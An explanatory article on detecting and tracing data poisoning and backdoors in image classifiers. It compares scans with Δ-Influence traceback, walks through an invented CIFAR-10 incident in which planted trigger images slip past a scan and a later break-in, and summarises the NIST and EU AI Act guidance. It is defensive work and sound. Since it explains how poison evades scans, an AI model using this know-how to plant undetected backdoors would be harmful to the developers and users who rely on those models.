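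**A scan can reduce the number of examples a developer has to examine during traceback.** The developer can keep the suspicious examples and trace the failure through those first. This would shorten gradient computation and clustering, which took most of the running time on the largest dataset Shan and colleagues tested. It would save less time on unlearning, because each fine-tuning run still uses the rest of the training set. However, the scan may have missed the poison responsible for the failure. If the failure persists after retraining without the shortlisted poison, the developer has to trace through the remaining data as well. Both Shan and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested scans as alternatives to traceback, not as a first stage, so their results do not show how much time this would save.

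### Starting a trace from poison that a scan found

If a scan has found one poisoned example, a developer could try tracing the rest without waiting for a failure, by treating that example as the failed input and looking for the training examples that influence it most.

Li and colleagues tried this with Witches' Brew. They gave Δ-Influence a poisoned training image directly, so the test shows what would happen if a scan had already found one.

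| Dataset | Starting point | Poison found | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Failed input | 97 of 500 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Poisoned training image | 42 of 500 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Failed input | 78 of 125 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Poisoned training image | 105 of 125 | 0% |

On CIFAR-100, the shortcut even found more of the poison than the trace from the failed input did.

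Li and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to differences in what the starting points depend on. All the effective poison images push the model towards the same mistake, so the failed input is linked to them all. The poison images aren't linked to one another in this way, because each looks like an ordinary member of its class with its own faint alteration, and the model might label it correctly even without the others.

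The removal tests suggest a possible reason why the datasets differ. An image that plays little part in the attack is probably little help in finding the images that do. On CIFAR-10, the attack did not depend on the 403 poisoned images that Δ-Influence missed, and a poisoned image chosen at random has about an 80% chance of being one of them. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding chance is 38%.

The shortcut is more promising for backdoors. A planted plane image has the same trigger and the same wrong label as the failures it causes, so it closely resembles a failed input. Li and colleagues say that starting from a poisoned training image also works for BadNets and the frequency trigger, but they advise against relying on it because a defender usually doesn't know what kind of attack they face.

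A developer who recognises the trigger can instead add it to a clean image and see whether the model makes a mistake. If it does, they have a real failure to trace before any user encounters one. This is impossible with Witches' Brew, because the developer cannot tell from the poison which input the attacker has chosen.

### One incident from the first scan to the second

Suppose a developer collects the CIFAR-10 images, including the 500 planted images of planes labelled "bird". Another supplier has added 125 images of trucks with a different altered pixel, labelled "deer". The incident is invented, but some of the numbers come from published tests of the individual steps.

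| Stage | Planted planes in the data | Planted trucks in the data | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 500 | 125 | The set-ups of two separate tests |
| After the first scan | 7 | 125 | Measured in those two tests |
| After a break-in | 257 | 125 | Illustrative |
| After traceback and removal | 7 | 125 | Illustrative |
| After a search for the altered pixel | 0 | 125 | Illustrative |
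| After a second scan | 0 | 3 | Trucks measured in a separate test |

The developer trains a network, runs spectral signatures and deletes 750 images from each class. This removes 493 planes but, in this scenario, none of the trucks. The developer keeps a copy of the scanned dataset and stores the 7,500 deleted images separately.

Before the second training run, an attacker breaks into the server and adds 250 more plane images with the same altered pixel. The scan cannot catch them because it has already finished. The retrained model passes validation and goes into service with a working backdoor.

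A user then reports a plane that the model called a bird. The service has saved the image, so the developer can run clustering and elimination. The first pass rules out one cluster, which makes poison a plausible cause. The trace finally flags 252 images: 250 of the 257 planes and two real birds. These illustrative figures imply 99% precision and 97% recall, similar to the results Shan and colleagues obtained for backdoors, but most of those tests used a much higher poisoning rate.

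Next, the developer compares the flagged images with the copy saved at the time of the scan. Of the 250 planes, 244 are missing from the copy, which points to a break-in after the scan. The other six came from the supplier of the original planes. A person inspects the two birds, which came from a third supplier, and finds nothing wrong. Without that inspection, the developer might have accused an honest supplier.

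The developer deletes the 250 planes and retrains. The seven that remain should be too few to matter, since the attack worked only 1.5% of the time when Tran and colleagues left seven in the data. The developer checks this by running the failed input again, along with other planes that have the same altered pixel.

A search for that pixel finds the last seven planes and the 493 among the stored images. The other 7,007 stored images lack it, so the developer can put them back after checking them for other poison. Traceback thus corrects most of the scan's false positives.

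None of these steps affects the trucks, because the user's failure did not depend on them and nobody has yet shown the model a truck with the second trigger. A successful trace is therefore not evidence that the rest of the data is clean.

The developer therefore scans again with SPECTRE. SPECTRE deletes images from only one class per run, so before the planted planes were removed, it might have chosen "bird". Now the "deer" class is more likely to stand out. When Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on 125 trucks labelled as deer, it found 122. If it misses the mislabelled trucks in this developer's data, the second backdoor will stay in the model until somebody uses it.

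### Official guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, covers both prevention and response. For prevention, it describes removing suspicious examples from the training data and then protecting the cleaned dataset with provenance and integrity checks. An integrity check could have stopped the second training run in the invented incident, because the files no longer matched the ones the developer had scanned.

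According to the taxonomy, cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. The taxonomy also calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and recommends access controls alongside data cleaning and provenance checks.

The taxonomy describes traceback as a way to find the source of an attack after deployment. It lists pruning (removing parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair a model with a backdoor. But Goel and colleagues found that retraining can fail if too much of the poison is still in the data.

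NIST describes AI 100-2 as voluntary guidance, but the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical solutions for these systems must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. Scanning can help prevent and detect poisoning, while traceback and repair are part of responding to it. Article 15 does not name a particular method, set a minimum detection rate, or require developers to keep the training data and failed inputs that a trace would need.
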